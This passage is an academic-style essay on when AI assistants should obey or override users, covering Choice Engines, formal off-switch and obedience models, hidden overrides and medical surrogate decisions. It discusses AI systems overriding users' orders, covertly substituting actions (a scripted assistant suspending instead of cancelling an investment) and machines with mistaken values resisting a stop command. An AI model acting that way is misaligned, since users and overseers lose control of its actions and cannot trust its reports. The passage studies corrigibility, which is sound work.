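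Each condition sounds like an improvement in someone's thinking, but together they describe a prudent, independent person who compares options and plans ahead, and living that way is one of several respectable ways to live. A system that relied on these conditions might predict that Marco would approve of saving more and that Teresa would approve of giving less. It would then present each prediction as the user's own considered wish.

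*Present bias* means discounting one's own future more than is reasonable given such things as the chance of dying first. Sunstein (2024) acknowledges in *Brave New World?* that calling it a mistake assumes that a person is one self who lasts through time. If John thinks that next year's John is somebody else, his indifference to that person's savings isn't obviously irrational. Sunstein accepts that people are single selves who should add up their well-being over time. Most people probably agree, but this is still a philosophical position, and an assistant that corrects for present bias has taken it on the user's behalf.

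A company could try to find a neutral reason for its conditions by asking people which ones they prefer. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman believed that most people would give much the same answer. In emails printed in *Daniel Kahneman and the concept of the true self* (Sugden, 2024), he writes that most people say their "true self" shows better when they are calm, have time to reflect and consider a question broadly. He adds that for many of us the true self eats fewer sweets than the real one.

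If Kahneman is right, the popularity of calm reflection is a decent reason to make it the default. The reason is also neutral, because it doesn't assume that calm people live better. It isn't a reason to apply that condition to Marco, who feels most himself on a dance floor. The assistant could ask him which of his moods should count, but his answer may differ between breakfast and midnight. Sugden, an economist and longtime critic of nudging, doubts that people consistently see their calm selves as their true selves.

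Some conditions for predicting what a user would endorse are much less contentious than others. Almost everyone would want their choice to rest on the right price and date, whatever they value, because hardly anyone's way of life depends on getting these wrong. Requiring that the user think much about next year is more contentious, because plenty of people's ways of life depend on not doing so.

### Cheaper tariffs and Mars bars

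The promise to correct only people's means and leave their ends alone can be easy to keep. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, give an example in which competing energy suppliers sell exactly the same product under complicated tariffs, and customers often fail to pick the cheapest. Calling this a mistake is fairly safe, since nearly everyone would rather pay less for the same amount of electricity.

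Their other cases have no such standard. In one experiment, workers choosing a free snack to be delivered a week later were more likely to pick something unhealthy if they chose in the late afternoon, when most people are hungrier. The time of day seems a poor reason to want a different snack the following week, but that doesn't show whether an apple or a Mars bar is the right choice. In another experiment, students choosing between a coffee mug and money put a median value of $3.12 on the mug, while students who already had the mug and were asked to sell it wanted $7.12. The two groups faced the same options, and nothing shows which price was mistaken.

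If Ana's assistant finds the same seats for 850 dollars on another site, it is in the same position as the energy customer's adviser and can safely suggest the cheaper ones. Whether she should go to the concert at all is more like the choice between the apple and the Mars bar. She judges it differently at midnight and at breakfast, and no error of hers explains the difference.

Many cases fall in between. Sunstein asks whether a buyer would want a car that costs 800 dollars more and saves 8,000 dollars in fuel over ten years. If the two cars are otherwise alike, that looks like a question about means. But cars also differ in looks, size and performance, and a buyer who turns down the saving may care more about those. One study he cites found that buyers valued a dollar of future fuel costs at only 16 to 39 cents when they bought the car, while others found that buyers pay close attention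 to fuel costs. So even in this heavily studied market, economists disagree about whether buyers are making a mistake that needs correcting.

### Sunstein's Choice Engines

Sunstein's proposal for AI is the most developed plan for correcting people's choices while leaving them free. A *Choice Engine*, as he defines it, uses information about a person to make recommendations. A simple one might list laptops under $1,200 that weigh less than three pounds and run for eight hours. With AI, it could also learn which mistakes a user tends to make and rank the options as good, better and best for them.

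His argument starts from the failures of help that treats everyone alike. Calorie labels seem to influence people with self-control problems, whom they are supposed to help, less than people without them. Graphic warnings on sugary drinks show a similar pattern, and the average person in a large sample would have paid about a dollar not to see them. Some households would pay to stop receiving reports on their energy use. An engine that had good information about its users could leave most of them alone and help the ones who need it.

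Choice Engines can be more or less paternalistic. In Sunstein's example of retirement plans, a moderately paternalistic engine puts obstacles in front of plans with high fees, such as extra clicks or an "Are you sure?" question. A highly paternalistic engine forbids those plans or makes them extremely hard to choose, and only this kind clearly overrides the employee's choice.

Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler use the term *libertarian paternalism* for paternalism that leaves people free to choose otherwise. In *Liberal AI*, Sunstein (2026) argues that Choice Engines can meet liberal standards because they preserve autonomy and respect dignity while helping people with poor information and biases. Marco can ignore a recommendation to save, so an engine that wrongly treats his spontaneity as a bias does him little harm.

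Sunstein's work gives the freedom to refuse less protection than this suggests. *Brave New World?* calls freedom of choice only a presumption, which can be overridden to promote human welfare when present bias is rampant and people do great harm to their future selves. Sunstein (2026), in *Paternalism after behavioral economics*, adds that the welfare case for compulsion is stronger when all or most people err. When people differ from one another, leaving them free is often better because a single rule would hurt many of them.

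Personalization weakens that last reason. A ban on expensive concert tickets would be crude, since it would stop people who will treasure the evening as well as people who will regret it. If an engine could tell the two groups apart, this reason for letting the second group buy tickets would disappear. If freedom of choice is valuable only because officials can't tell people apart, the case for letting anyone refuse the engine's advice weakens as the engine improves. Sunstein can avoid this conclusion by relying on the autonomy and dignity that *Liberal AI* mentions. But then those values protect Ana's refusal even when it is a mistake, and her welfare no longer decides the matter.

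He also acknowledges that the engines could be too crude, have biases of their own or serve their owners. When he asked ChatGPT for a guide to manipulating people into buying an expensive car, it gave him ten techniques and some remarks about ethics, which he notes a seller could easily ignore. He wants consumer protection law to cover such systems.

### Whether there is a true preference underneath

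Sunstein and Thaler say that a nudge should make people better off "as judged by themselves". In *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, Sunstein (2017) sorted the cases to make this phrase more precise. Some people know what they want and only need help getting it, and others have a self-control problem. Still others have preferences that depend on how the choice is presented. Thomas, for example, wants an operation when his doctor dwells on the benefits but not when the doctor dwells on the risks.

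Sunstein thought that Thomas would be happy with his decision whichever way the doctor steered him. Sugden replied in 2018 that Thomas may stop being happy with it once he sees the question from the other side. If he agrees to the operation and then, shortly before it, reads a medical website that emphasizes the risks, he may wish he had refused. His judgment supports both options, so the doctor can't use the phrase "as judged by themselves" to choose between them.

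To break the tie, the doctor needs Thomas to have a further, underlying preference that he would reveal if he were fully informed and made no errors. Sugden thinks psychology gives no grounds for believing in such preferences. Infante and his co-authors say this idea treats a person as an *inner rational agent* trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. The shell's faults explain the person's mistakes, but nobody explains how the inner agent reasons or why it would be rational. If they are right, there may be no fact about what Thomas would endorse on reflection for a forecast to get right or wrong.

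Kahneman thought this went too far, and in emails to Sugden he described a case about theatre tickets. When people imagine losing a ticket, they tend to say they wouldn't buy another, but when they imagine losing the same amount in cash, they tend to say they would still buy a ticket. Kahneman reported that people who answered the lost-ticket question first often changed to buying when they reached the cash question, while people who took the questions in the opposite order stuck with buying. He concluded that they trusted their answer to the broader question. But he also described people who had given conflicting answers to a choice about saving lives, depending on whether it was worded in terms of lives saved or lives lost. He said they were "dumbfounded" when they saw the conflict and had no idea which answer was really theirs.

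He describes both observations as informal. They suggest that people only sometimes have a considered preference that a system could predict. An assistant that always gave a forecast with a percentage attached would make the cases with and without such a preference look the same.

*The econ within or the econ above* defends the search for people's underlying preferences without assuming an inner agent. It appeals to structural rationality, which broadly means that a person's attitudes fit together, rather than to how people reason. This may answer the complaint about bad psychology, but it doesn't obviously help Thomas, who could make his attitudes fit together either by having the operation or by refusing it.

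Sugden accepts that "as judged by themselves" makes sense for people who recognize their own lack of self-control, such as a student who keeps drinking more than she wants to. But he questions how common they are, and suggests counting how many people use tools to restrain themselves. He cites a news report about a British betting firm that gave its 2.7 million online users a "panic button" to lock themselves out of their accounts for a while. Users locked about 3,000 accounts a week, or roughly one in 900. That is fewer than we would expect if many gamblers privately wanted to be stopped, though the gamblers in most trouble may be the least likely to press the button. However common such people are, a panic button needs no theory of the true self, because users decide whether to press it and the company doesn't have to judge what they should prefer.

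### A system that is usually right

Freedom to refuse means less if people stop using it. The Cosmos Institute's reply to *Liberal AI* argues that this would happen even if Choice Engines worked exactly as Sunstein hopes. Each time the engine chooses better than Ana would have alone, it becomes more sensible for her to defer to it. The more she defers, the less practice she gets at choosing, and the wider the gap between her judgment and the engine's becomes. At every step, she would still score well on a measure of her welfare and options. She can still say no, but she becomes less able to judge when she should. The reply adds that people who have learned to trust a good engine are easy for a bad one to exploit.

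One could answer that people already rely on experts without any loss of character, and that few drivers regret losing their map-reading skills. Sunstein describes satellite navigation as paternalistic, but Sugden objects that the word means nothing if it covers every adviser people hire, from mechanics to chefs. The navigation example suggests that the danger lies in who chooses the goal. A driver chooses the destination and the system works out the route. The Cosmos Institute fears a system that gradually chooses people's goals too, because it decides what counts as a bias and what counts as a preference. Marco might come to see his old life as a series of mistakes and believe that he had reached this conclusion himself.

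Neutrality of justification does not prevent users from growing more alike. Even if the engine's designers have neutral reasons for every recommendation, its users might still converge in the direction that the conditions of reflection favour. A later section covers experiments on whether this happens and how quickly.

### Whether neutrality binds companies

Rawls didn't expect churches, universities or clubs to be neutral. He thought the state was special because its power is coercive and because people ordinarily enter a political society by birth and leave it by death. A vegan supermarket is free to be partisan, and the maker of an AI assistant might be too.

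Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, examine when an assistant's built-in values would coerce its users. In their example, an assistant refuses to buy meat because its norms forbid it. Any coercion comes from the people who set the norms and works through the assistant, much as an abusive partner can coerce someone by controlling their bank account. Steingrüber and Baum think whether the refusal is coercive depends on the user's alternatives. A user who can easily buy the meat herself or switch to a different assistant is no more coerced than a customer of a vegan supermarket. But she may well be coerced if that assistant has become the standard way to shop, so that she can't get meat without great trouble.

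They conclude that several assistants with different values should be available for every purpose, and they warn against both monopolies and AI systems that are too uniformly aligned. Having five competing companies wouldn't help Marco much if all five treated impatience as a defect.

Leaving an assistant may also be harder than changing supermarkets. If an assistant predicts Ana well, it is because it has years of her purchases and messages, and a new one would have none of these unless she could take her records with her. The more accurate its forecasts are, the more she loses by leaving. So the usual defence of overriding her, that the assistant knows her well, is also a reason to doubt that she can freely leave.

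A company could instead let the people affected decide its assistant's norms. Steingrüber and Baum argue that any voting or discussion procedure has norms of its own that some people may reject, and that what everyone can agree on may be too little to guide a system. A majority vote would give more guidance, but it might well go against Marco and Teresa.

There are grounds besides coercion for asking companies to be neutral. Rawls also singled out society's basic institutions because their effects on people's lives are so deep and begin so early, and an assistant that a child grows up with might have similar effects. But a strict duty of neutrality would forbid assistants designed for observant Muslims or for people in recovery from gambling, which seem to wrong no one, since their users know what they are getting and want it. The complaint is stronger against a general-purpose assistant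 that people can't easily do without and that acts on an undisclosed, contested view of the good life.

Laukkonen and colleagues, who include researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, openly want AI to promote human flourishing. They describe four families of theory, which identify flourishing with pleasure and the absence of suffering, the satisfaction of desires, a list of things that are good whether or not anyone wants them, or the exercise of virtues. They recommend balancing all four. This is broader than most perfectionism, but it isn't neutral, because virtue is among the goals even for someone who rejects the whole idea of it. They acknowledge that any target for AI includes a cultural standpoint and that many people will find it unhelpful or even harmful.

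They also deny that today's assistants are neutral. Refusing to explain how to build a bomb is uncontroversial, but an assistant may also help someone run a factory farm more efficiently, which takes a side too. This is a fair point about harm to others, but it carries less weight against an assistant that simply carries out Ana's purchases, because only her own interests are at stake.

Laukkonen and colleagues propose that companies share the choice of values by building base models that communities and users could adapt. Some users could pick a system that does as they say, while others could pick one that holds them to their long-term aims. The company would then be neutral between assistants, even though each assistant might not be neutral itself. Laukkonen and colleagues contrast this with China, where the law requires generative AI to conform to core socialist values. Other parts of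 the paper are harder to reconcile with this neutrality. They suggest that an assistant's memory could rank a user's reflective values and long-term projects above impulsive requests, making the system a curator of the user's flourishing. They leave open when a system may resist what someone says they want.

Sunstein points out that inertia keeps people in pension plans that don't suit them. Many users will likewise never change an assistant's default setting, so the default will decide how it treats them. If the default is a curator, the assistant will treat Marco's midnight requests as noise until he finds and changes the setting. If the default is to follow orders, after a warning where one is useful, some people will make purchases that a curator would have stopped. That default isn't neutral in its effects either, since it suits Marco better than someone who struggles with impulses.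 But the company can justify it without any view about how people should live, by arguing that the money belongs to the person spending it.

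## Which mistake is worse: formal models of obeying and overriding

An assistant that follows orders by default will sometimes buy things its users regret, and one that protects users by default will sometimes block things they would have been glad of. Deciding which default does less harm requires judging how bad each kind of error is and estimating how often each would happen. Simple mathematics can show how to combine these judgments but can't supply them.

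### How sure an assistant would have to be

Let $p$ be the chance that Ana would reject her order on reflection. Let $D$ be the loss from a deferential error, and $P$ the loss from a paternalistic one. If the assistant complies, its expected loss is $pD$. If it refuses, its expected loss is $(1-p)P$. Refusing does less harm when $pD$ is larger than $(1-p)P$, which works out as

$$p > \frac{P}{P+D}.$$

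Suppose a regretted purchase would cost Ana $900, and missing a concert she would have loved would be as bad for her as losing $300, even after counting the money she keeps. The assistant should then refuse if it puts the chance of regret above 300/(300 + 900), or 0.25, even though most refusals close to that bar would be mistakes. The bar depends only on the ratio of the two losses. It is 0.5 if they are equal and 0.75 if missing the concert is three times as bad as wasting the money.

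Few people would keep an assistant that refused their orders on a one-in-four suspicion. One reason is that the formula treats a correct override as free. If the decision was Ana's to make, refusing her costs something even when the forecast is right, because it takes away her sovereignty. Call that cost $S$ and charge it to every override, right or wrong. The bar becomes

$$p > \frac{P+S}{P+D}.$$

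With $S$ at 450 dollars, the assistant has to be more than 62.5% sure to justify refusing. With $S$ at 900, even certainty would only make refusing break even, so no forecast is accurate enough. Two people can therefore agree on how likely Ana is to regret the tickets and how much she would mind, but disagree about the refusal because they assign different values to $S$.

Groll would probably reject both formulas, because the second still weighs Ana's say against other things. Van Oosterum, who favours that kind of weighing, could accept the second. But $S$ has to grow with how much a decision matters to the person making it. Suppose Ana tells the assistant to put 90,000 dollars of savings into a friend's restaurant, and wrongly refusing would cost her the equivalent of 30,000. If $S$ stays at 450, the bar falls back to about 0.25, although most people would say this decision is more hers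 than the one about tickets. Purchase records don't show how fast $S$ should grow.

### False alarms

The rule depends on $p$, the chance that Ana would reject this particular order. A company is more likely to know how often its predictor is right, which is a different number.

If users would regret 100 of 1,000 late-night orders, a predictor that is right 90% of the time flags 90 of those 100 and wrongly flags 90 of the other 900. Half of its flags are false, so $p$ is 0.5 for a flagged order, which is above the threshold of 0.25 but below the threshold of 0.625. Refusing all 180 flagged orders saves users 81,000 dollars and costs them 27,000 in missed concerts, a gain of 54,000. Counting a cost of 450 dollars for each refusal adds 81,000 in costs and turns the gain into a loss of 27,000.

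The table shows what share of alarms would be right for different predictors and different rates of regret.

| Users would regret | Predictor right 74% of the time | Right 90% of the time | Right 99% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% of orders | 5% | 16% | 67% |
| 10% of orders | 24% | 50% | 92% |
| 30% of orders | 55% | 79% | 98% |

The 74% column matches the better of the two agents in Ellis and Huang's lottery experiment, but predicting someone's next choice between lotteries is probably easier than predicting what they would think of a purchase after reflection. How often a user regrets purchases, shown in the rows, matters as much as the predictor's accuracy. Marco spends freely and rarely regrets it, so he belongs in the top row, where five out of six alarms are false even if the predictor is right 90% of the time. If the predictor learned which orders are suspicious from more cautious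 people, it will also flag his orders more often.

### The off-switch game

Computer scientists have studied a related choice, between acting on a best guess about what a person wants and letting the person decide. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) addresses the concern that machines might stop people from turning them off. In the game, a robot is considering an action. The human knows what the action is worth to her, but the robot has only an estimate. The robot can act at once, switch itself off (worth 0), or announce its plan and wait for the human to let it go ahead or switch it off. Its only goal is to do what is best for her.

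Suppose a robot is considering an action worth +10 with probability 0.9 and −20 with probability 0.1. Acting at once is worth 9 − 2 = 7 on average. If the robot waits and the human always judges correctly, she allows the good action and blocks the bad one, so waiting is worth 9. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that when the human always judges correctly, waiting is never worse than acting, and is strictly better whenever the robot is at all unsure whether the action is good or bad, even if it is 99% confident.

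People make mistakes, though. If the human gives the wrong answer at rate $e$, she lets the good action through less often and the bad one more often, and waiting is worth

$$9(1-e) - 2e = 9 - 11e.$$

That is more than 7 only if $e$ is below 2/11, or about 18%. In the paper's extreme example, a driverless car is taking a toddler to preschool, and showing the child a big red off switch would be irresponsible.

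For beliefs that follow a bell curve, the paper gives a general formula for $\Delta$, the advantage of waiting over the best alternative:

$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\dot\pi^H] - |\mu|\Pr(C).$$

Here $\mu$ is the robot's best estimate of the action's value and $\sigma^2$ measures its uncertainty. $\dot\pi^H$ is how much more likely the human is to allow the action as its value to her rises, and $\Pr(C)$ is the chance that she goes against the robot's best guess. The first part is the value of her answer as information, and the second is what the robot would lose if her corrections were random. Waiting is better when the robot is unsure and her answers reflect what is good for her.

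A robot with no uncertainty should therefore wait only for a human who never errs. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show in simulations that designers who respond by keeping the robot less confident than its evidence warrants make it less useful, especially when it has many actions to choose from.

The 18% also depends on the numbers used. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, describes an assistant, Rob, that is 90% sure Alice would like an expensive hotel. Rob's estimate of the booking's value to her is spread evenly from −10 to 90. Booking without asking is worth 40 and asking first is worth 40.5. If there is more than about a 1.2% chance that Alice's answer will mislead Rob, whether through a bad line, a lie or self-deception, Rob does better by booking without asking.

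Rob could also ask, hear her say no, and book anyway. If 2% of answers mislead, no answer would change which option Rob calculates to be best. Neth concludes that the game doesn't remove the problem it was meant to solve, which is that designers must specify a person's preferences correctly. An uncertain machine was supposed to defer instead, but whether it defers depends on its initial beliefs, which are presumably just as hard to get right.

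Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, worked out the answer for any pattern of human error. It depends on only five numbers: the chance that the action is good, the average gain if it is, the average loss if it isn't, and how often the human judges correctly in each case. In the example above, if the human allows every bad action but never blocks a good one, waiting is worth 7, the same as acting. If she blocks every bad action but also blocks more than 22% of good ones, waiting is worse than acting.

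In Ana's case, the action the assistant is considering is "don't buy the tickets." Overriding her corresponds to acting at once, and giving her a warning she can dismiss corresponds to waiting. Her typical mistake at midnight would be to dismiss a good warning, which is the kind of mistake that counts against waiting. In the game, the assistant has a reason to listen to Ana only as long as it expects her to judge well, and there is no penalty like $S$.

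### A robot that learns from orders

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) models a human who gives a robot a series of orders. Each available action has features, such as price or speed, and the human gives each feature a weight. She knows the weights, but the robot doesn't. Her orders usually reflect them, but she sometimes orders the wrong action, more often when it is nearly as good as the right one. The robot estimates the weights from all her orders so far, then takes the action that would be best if its estimate were right, whether or not she ordered it.

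The paper measures two things. *Obedience* is the probability that the robot does what she ordered. The *autonomy advantage* is how much better she does, on average, than if the robot had simply obeyed:

$$\Delta_n = \mathbb{E}[R(s_n, \pi_R(h)) - R(s_n, o_n)].$$

Here $R$ is the value to her of an action in situation $s_n$, $\pi_R(h)$ is the robot's action given the history $h$, and $o_n$ is her order. A robot that always obeys has an advantage of zero, so any gain requires some disobedience. Milli and colleagues prove that if the robot's model is correct, the best robot never does worse than an obedient one, and it obeys every order only if she never errs. The more mistakes she makes, the more she eventually gains, but the more slowly the robot learns from her. In the long run, the robot carries out an order only when it is the best one she could have given.

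This is the most precise case for acting on predicted endorsement, and it explicitly assumes that the human has fixed preferences and knows them perfectly. Her order matters only as evidence of those preferences, so Groll's complaint about Bob's doctor applies to the robot too.

The result reverses when the model leaves out something the person cares about. Suppose an assistant chooses journeys by price and speed, and its model assumes that nobody wants to pay more or arrive later. Ana orders a train that is slower and more expensive than the flight, because she doesn't want to fly. No weights the model allows would make the train the best choice, and Milli and colleagues prove that such a robot never carries out an order like that, so the assistant books the flight. In their simulations, robots with missing features disobeyed more than they should have, and could leave the human worse off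 than blind obedience would have. Robots with extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than they needed to but still did better than an obedient robot. Real assistants are more likely to have missing features than extra ones, because people care about things that nobody has thought to record.

The paper also compares ways of estimating the weights. The simplest picks whichever weights make the orders so far most likely. A robot that uses it obeys the first order whenever any robot of this kind would, and it acts the same way even if it misjudges how often the human errs. The theoretically best robot can act differently if it makes that mistake, so an assistant designed that way could override Ana because it has wrongly concluded that she is careless.

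Milli and colleagues also use first orders to detect missing features. Their robot obeys for a trial period, ten orders in the simulation, and checks whether its model would have had it obey each one if that order had come first. If the model often fails this check, the robot keeps obeying. They conclude that designers should aim for robots that decide intelligently when to obey, but should meanwhile make them "err on the side of obedience". Their evidence comes from proofs and simulated people, so it doesn't show how often a real robot's model would be good enough to end the trial period.

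### When the mistake is in the machine

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, replied that a trial period catches only some errors. Suppose an assistant's records label both standing and seated tickets as "concert tickets". It predicts all of Ana's orders correctly during the trial, then starts buying her seated tickets, even though she always stands.

Carey also gives an example in which a robot has a 10% chance of a sign error in its model of the human's values. In half of those cases, it does something that lowers her payoff by 50 points, whatever she orders. This reduces the average result by 2.5 points, more than the 2 points she would gain from the best possible outcome, so she would do better without the robot. A stop command doesn't help if the robot evaluates it like any other order, because the faulty values favour carrying on. If programmers build the robot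 to obey the stop command without evaluating it, she can get 0.9 points on average. Carey therefore wants a small stop mechanism, simple enough to check rigorously, that works even when the rest of the system is wrong. A faulty robot might still avoid situations where the mechanism applies.

For Ana, the equivalent would be an instruction such as "buy them anyway" that goes straight to payment without passing through the predictor. An assistant could get around that too by never telling her about the concert.

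Even a well-designed predictor can become overconfident. *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, a post about the off-switch game on an AI safety research forum, opens with a comment about an AI convinced that its user loves vanilla ice cream. When the user asks for chocolate, the AI can attribute the request to a bias against admitting to plain tastes, and then take every protest as confirmation. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) similarly finds that when people make mistakes, a machine without uncertainty has no reason to leave its off switch working.

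### When each side has information the other lacks

In the original game, the human knows everything relevant. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption. In its example, a person wants to delete some files, and only she knows whether her computer runs operating system version 1.0 or 2.0. Only the assistant knows which version the code it has obtained was written for. The table gives the value of running the code, and not running it is worth 0.

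| Her computer | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

All four combinations of code and version are equally likely. If the assistant always asks but can't describe the code, her best policy is to say yes only on version 2.0, for an average payoff of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. If it runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the average payoff is (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. So acting without permission can be best even when the human reasons perfectly, because the assistant has information she lacks.

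Garber and colleagues also prove that if one side can tell the other everything it has observed, the other side can safely make every decision. This is a good argument for warning Ana instead of overruling her. The assistant can give her its relevant facts, the price and the date her rent is due, in one sentence. Ana would find it much harder to explain everything that makes the concert matter to her, so she should decide. The proof assumes a rational human and free communication, and they warn that letting the two sides exchange only a limited amount of information can lead the assistant to defer less.

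### Errors that stay hidden

All these models compare the two errors by adding up losses, as if people found out about both. In practice, people usually notice a deferential error more easily. If the assistant buys tickets that Ana regrets, she sees the bill, and she can resell them or change her instructions. If it wrongly refuses, she misses the concert and never learns how good it would have been.

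Hidden overrides are worse than open resistance because the person may not know there is anything to correct. In Yang's (2026) *When History Overrides Intent*, 360 people played investors who wrote a letter promoting a startup with an AI assistant's help, then decided to withdraw and told the assistant to write a cancellation letter. For 60 of them, the scripted assistant wrote a letter that only suspended the investment. Forty-five sent it, and 11 of those still reported at the end that they intended to cancel. When the assistant openly resisted instead, fewer people sent a letter, so some did not get the action they wanted, but the letters people did send carried out their decision. The investment was imaginary, so people may have read less carefully than they would with their own money at stake.

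Overriding users also removes the evidence needed to tell whether the predictor works. In the earlier example, the assistant refuses 180 orders and carries out 820, of which users regret 10. The company's records will show regret falling from 10% of purchases to about 1.2%, but that figure leaves out the 90 people whom the assistant wrongly refused. Asking them later whether they mind isn't a reliable check, because the refusal may have influenced their answer. To measure how often the assistant refuses wrongly, the company would have to carry out some flagged orders, for example a random sample with a warning, and count how many users regret them.

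Overriding users can also make what they say less reliable. If Ana learns that her assistant refuses late-night fun, she may start describing concerts as work events. Neth notes that people can mislead a machine for strategic reasons, and in the off-switch game misleading answers are a reason to stop deferring. An assistant can then override users more because its earlier overrides led them to mislead it.

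The difference grows with scale. When people make their own choices, a choice that is a mistake for one person is often good for another, and they can learn from each other. A single predictor used by millions makes the same mistake about everyone it misclassifies in the same way. At the rates above, it would wrongly refuse 90,000 orders in every million, and most of them might come from people like Marco. Nobody in that group could learn from the experience of someone whose order had gone through.

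Finally, Ana can be held responsible for a bad purchase because she chose it. A wrong refusal leaves her with a loss she didn't choose, and the company may reply that it was only protecting her. These differences don't make a paternalistic error worse in every case, but they do suggest that $P$ should include the information nobody will learn and the mistakes nobody will correct, and that companies that measure only regret will set $P$ too low.

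### Orders that nobody can reverse

Obedience can also do permanent damage. Ana might tell the assistant to delete the only copies of her family photographs, or to send her savings to a caller who pretends to be from her bank. She would discover the fraud only after the money had gone. Obedience isn't always less harmful across many users either. One convincing fraud can deceive thousands of people in a week, and if their assistants all obey, they all lose money.

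Wrong refusals can also be irreversible, for example when a refusal makes a bid on a house miss its deadline. So the argument from correction favours whichever option is easier to reverse, which is not always obedience. Neth imagines that Rob is considering a plan to stop climate change that would permanently turn the sky orange, and is confident enough to go ahead without asking. People would want to be asked first, even if the chance of a mistake were small.

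The decision rule can take this into account. Suppose Ana would lose 20,000 dollars to the caller if the payment is a scam, while holding a genuine payment until the next day would cost her 200. If holding it against her wishes counts as an override, with $S$ at 450, the threshold for holding is a scam probability of 650/20,200, or about 3%. Near that threshold, the great majority of the payments the assistant held would be genuine. The policy is reasonable only because a day's delay costs so little, and the same 3% suspicion wouldn't justify refusing the payment permanently. If Ana has been deceived about who is calling, holding the payment is only soft paternalism.

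### Asking, delaying and refusing openly

There are usually options besides obeying and refusing. For a flagged order, $p$ is 0.5, and $D$, $P$ and $S$ keep their earlier values of 900, 300 and 450. Suppose, using invented rates, that a midnight message giving the price and the rent date would change Ana's mind in 30% of the cases she would regret and none of the others, and would annoy her by an amount equivalent to 5 dollars. Asking her at breakfast would change her mind in 80%.

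| What the assistant does | Expected loss in dollars |
|---|---|
| Buys the tickets | 450 |
| Refuses | 600 |
| Asks at midnight and does as she says | 320 |
| Waits until breakfast, with tickets sure to remain | 90 |
| Waits until breakfast, with a 50% chance that they sell out | 345 |

If the tickets are sure to remain, waiting is easily the best option. If they may sell out, waiting sometimes turns into a refusal, which brings both $S$ and the loss of any concert she would have enjoyed. Asking at once is better than waiting when the chance of selling out is above about 45%. For someone who thinks $S$ is zero, refusing has a loss of 150 and is better than asking at midnight.

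Asking needs much weaker evidence than overriding. On these figures, a question is worth its 5-dollar cost whenever $p$ is above about 2%, while a refusal requires $p$ to be above 62.5%. For a 10-dollar order, asking is never worth the cost, because even if regret were certain, it would save only 3 dollars on average. *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* makes the same point with a household robot that asks for approval before it picks up a mug or rinses a plate, and so never does anything its owner objects to but is practically useless.

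Questions also lose their effect with repetition. *When not to help* (Steyvers, 2025) models an assistant that estimates how engaged its user still is, and weighs the help it could give now against the risk that the user will start ignoring it or turn it off. If Ana gets a warning with every purchase, she'll soon dismiss them without reading, and the 30% will fall towards zero. A company might then take her dismissals as proof that asking doesn't work and only refusing does, when the company caused the problem by asking too often.

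An assistant that refuses can still let the user overrule it. In *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines*, Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026) argue that a machine should always give its reasons for refusing, and that users should be able to overrule a refusal when the danger is to themselves but not when it is to bystanders, who haven't agreed to the risk. Slavkovik and colleagues rank a robot's refusal to fetch a beer because its owner is an alcoholic among the refusals that are most acceptable to overrule. Someone who overrules a refusal has to show that they have the authority to do so and accept liability for the result.

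Some of the position paper's rules need more work. It lets users overrule a refusal made on ethical or legal grounds if they take responsibility, which seems wrong when the order is to send fraudulent emails to strangers. It is also inconsistent about danger to the user. Its general rule lets people accept risks to themselves, but in one example a blind person shouldn't be able to command a robot guide dog to cross in front of a car running a red light. The owner doesn't know about the car, so the robot's refusal would be soft paternalism, and the general rule could make an exception for that.

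A refusal that Ana can cancel with one more instruction works much like a question, but it becomes an override if she has to argue for twenty minutes first. Some users want to be refused. Yang describes a programmer who told an assistant at the start of a project not to write complete code, because they wanted to learn. When they later asked for a complete piece of the program, the assistant declined, and they were delighted. In the decision rule, giving permission in advance lowers $S$, while a prediction that Ana would have given it affects only $p$.

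## Medicine: predicting the wishes of patients who cannot speak

An assistant that overrides Ana has to be fairly sure that she would reject her order on reflection. Medical researchers have studied for decades how well one person can predict another's considered wishes, because many patients are unconscious or confused when somebody has to decide whether to keep them alive.

### Deciding as the patient would have decided

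In the United States, at least 70% of deaths in intensive care follow a decision to withhold or withdraw life-sustaining treatment, and only about 5% of the patients can make that decision themselves. *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* gives these figures and describes the usual procedure. If the patient has written an advance directive, doctors and family follow it. Otherwise a *surrogate*, usually a close relative, uses *substituted judgment*, which means making the decision the patient would have made. If the surrogate knows too little about the patient's wishes, the surrogate chooses what is best for the patient.

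*Paediatric Preference Prediction*, a 2026 paper, divides substituted judgment into a question and a moral claim. The question is what the patient would decide in these circumstances if they could, and the claim is that the answer should determine the treatment. Enoch's example of an unconscious Christian Scientist shows the claim's appeal, since her faith still seems to count when she can't speak. Researchers can test how well relatives answer the question.

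### How often relatives are right

Because patients in a coma can't confirm a prediction of their wishes, researchers ask people who can still decide what treatment they would want if they lost that ability, then ask their surrogates to guess the answers. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) reports the main review of such studies. The review covered 16 studies, with 151 hypothetical scenarios, 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates, and 19,526 paired answers. One scenario asks patients to imagine that they have been in a coma on a breathing machine for months after a stroke and probably won't wake up, and to say whether doctors should try to revive them if their heart stops. Overall, surrogates guessed correctly about 68% of the time.

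Random guessing on a yes-or-no question would be right about half the time, so 68% isn't much to rely on when someone's life is at stake. Surrogates did no better when patients had picked them than when state law had appointed them as next of kin, and discussing the patient's wishes beforehand didn't improve their predictions. Several studies found that doctors did even worse. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, a 2024 review, reports agreement from 33% to 100%, with a median of 71%. It includes a 1994 study of 50 pairs in which earlier discussion was associated with better predictions, so talking may help some families.

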